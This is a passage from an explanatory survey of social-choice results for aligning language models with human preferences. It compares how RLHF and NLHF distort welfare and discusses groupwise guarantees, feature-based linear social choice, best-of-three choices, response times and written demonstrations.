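If c is drawn for comparisons 150 times as often as a or b, RLHF mostly learns how a and b fare against c. Both usually lose to c, but b wins 3.6% of the time and a only 3.2%, because a few people strongly prefer b. RLHF therefore gives b a higher reward and loses a factor of 6.5 in welfare, even though a would beat b in 71% of direct comparisons. At β = 10, a similar example loses a factor of about 500. NLHF avoids this mistake because the models it can compare against include one that gives a.

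Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this loss depends on a mismatch between the distribution of responses in the comparisons and the distribution the reference model produces. If the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has distortion only of order β. A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss by sampling the responses to be compared from the reference model.

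RLHF's distortion can also be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' comparisons, because it fits the same kind of reward and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

These guarantees compare a model with the best single policy for everyone, but a model that knows something about its users can treat them differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend NLHF so that its guarantee holds at once for every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison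 per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. The group with the largest loss had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary NLHF.

### When responses have known features

The limit on what one comparison per person can reveal depends on people's utilities being unrestricted. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that responses have known features, such as length and tone, and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. They scale each person's weights to form a vector of length 1, which puts everyone on a common scale. They also assume that the developer can find two responses that differ in any chosen combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest total welfare, even if people always choose the response they prefer.

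Suppose each person compares two responses whose features differ in a random direction, and an arrow of length 1 points from the loser to the winner. A person's possible arrows fill the half of all directions that agrees with their weights, so their average arrow points along those weights, and its length is the same for everyone. If everyone's weight vector also has the same length, averaging the arrows across people gives the direction of the population's average weights, which determines the best response. This assumption excludes people who care less than others about every feature.

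One comparison per person is not enough if the developer also cares about equality. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but an egalitarian would choose the first. To choose this way, the developer has to know how people differ. For example, half the people in one population might want long answers and half short ones, while those in another are split between a formal and a casual tone. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, but an egalitarian would choose a medium length for the first and a neutral tone for the second.

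The developer can tell the difference by asking each person to compare a long formal answer with a short casual one, and then a long casual answer with a short formal one. People who disagree about length pick two long answers or two short ones, while people who disagree about tone pick one long and one short. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. One comparison is also enough if people say whether their preference is strong. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and co-authors found that one comparison per person is also too few for egalitarian aims when choices are noisy. An even split can also come from people who have no preference but had to pick something, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines.

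Known features can also improve the guarantees for full rankings by people who choose perfectly. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* assumes that each response has d non-negative feature scores that add up to 1, and that each person has d non-negative weights that also add up to 1. The available responses must be varied enough that a mixture of them could match any person's weights. One deterministic rule shortlists the highest-scoring response for each feature, then picks the shortlisted response that is the favourite of the most people.

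A person's largest weight is at least 1/d, and the shortlisted response for that feature scores at least 1/d on it. So everyone values their favourite on the shortlist at 1/d² or more. The shortlist has at most d responses, so by the same counting as for plurality, the rule achieves at least 1/d³ of the best possible welfare, however many responses there are in total.

A randomised rule achieves order √d, which is the best possible. With d = 16 features and M = 1,000,000 responses, √d is 4, while √M is 1,000. But language models usually represent text with thousands of features, and with 4,096 features √d is 64.

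A bound that depends only on d does not get worse when a model rephrases the same answer in many ways. But Halpern and colleagues explain that in standard RLHF, adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others, because it changes what people compare them with. They also report that if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, RLHF can score a response below one that everybody considers worse.

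### Best-of-three choices and response times

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, studied what a developer can learn by asking people to pick the best of three options. They assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one option may be more likely to like another. Suppose the options are two nearly identical soups and a cake, all equally good on average. If people choose between any two of them, half pick each. But if people choose from all three, about half pick the cake and about a quarter pick each soup. If the three options were unrelated, a third would pick each.

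They prove that, once we fix the zero point and the overall scale, best-of-three choices reveal all the averages and correlations, but pairwise choices cannot. In this model, pairwise choices are still enough to find the option with the highest average utility. The normal distribution is symmetric, so that option wins a majority against each of the others. The correlations are more useful for predicting what else a person will like, or for choosing several options to offer together.

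How long people take to choose can reveal how strongly they feel, without any extra questions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount b. People tend to decide sooner when the utility gap between the options is larger. In the bread example, people without the allergy would take about two and a half times as long to choose as people with it, even though the two groups' choices cancel out.

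Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. They make a person's weight positive if the person picks the first option and negative if they pick the second. The average of these signed weights equals the population's average utility gap. The method needs only one anonymous choice per person, with its response time, and can estimate b from the same data. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between payments at different dates, it did as well as a method that was given b, while estimates from choices alone remained biased.

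The method requires everyone to have the same b, which amounts to assuming a common β. Otherwise a cautious person looks like someone who barely cares. It also needs adjusting for reading time, which may be most of the recorded time if the responses are long. Standard data sets for training language models do not yet record response times.

### Written answers as demonstrations

Before the comparison stage, developers often train a model to imitate answers people have written. This stage is closer to the setting of Fickinger and colleagues, because each person supplies one preferred answer. If everyone writes their favourite answer and the model reproduces those answers in the same proportions, it is following random dictatorship.

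Answers that people write themselves can be more or less informative than comparisons. In the example with 100 people and a shared second choice, nobody would write the answer that is best for the group, although it would win almost all its comparisons. With the 100 bread recipes, a fifth of people would write the safe one and the rest would be spread over the other 99. The safe recipe would therefore be the most common answer, even though comparisons give no information about it.

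Gaps in the written answers can also affect the comparison stage, because the model trained to imitate those answers usually becomes the reference model. Under the RLHF formula, a response that the reference model gives once in a million times needs a reward about 13.8 × λ higher to become as likely as one it nearly always gives. If nobody writes a good compromise, people may rarely see it in comparisons, and even a high reward may not make it common.

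The proof about best actions also applies to comparisons, as the bread example shows. But the claim that people reveal only the top of their utility function doesn't hold for comparisons, because they also cover options below the person's favorite, and noisy choices depend on how much the options differ in utility.

Written answers resemble best actions less closely. Ruth chooses from three chores she knows, but no writer can consider every possible answer, so the one they write may not be their favourite. Halpern and colleagues note that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at describing it. Ruth also chooses for herself and lives with the result, while a paid writer may be following instructions about what other people want.

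A language model also answers many different prompts, whereas the housemates' robot faces the same three chores every evening. Two populations that respond identically to one prompt may respond differently to another, and a developer who knows how utilities depend on features can use those differences to tell the populations apart. This is why one comparison per person can be enough in the method of Ge and colleagues.
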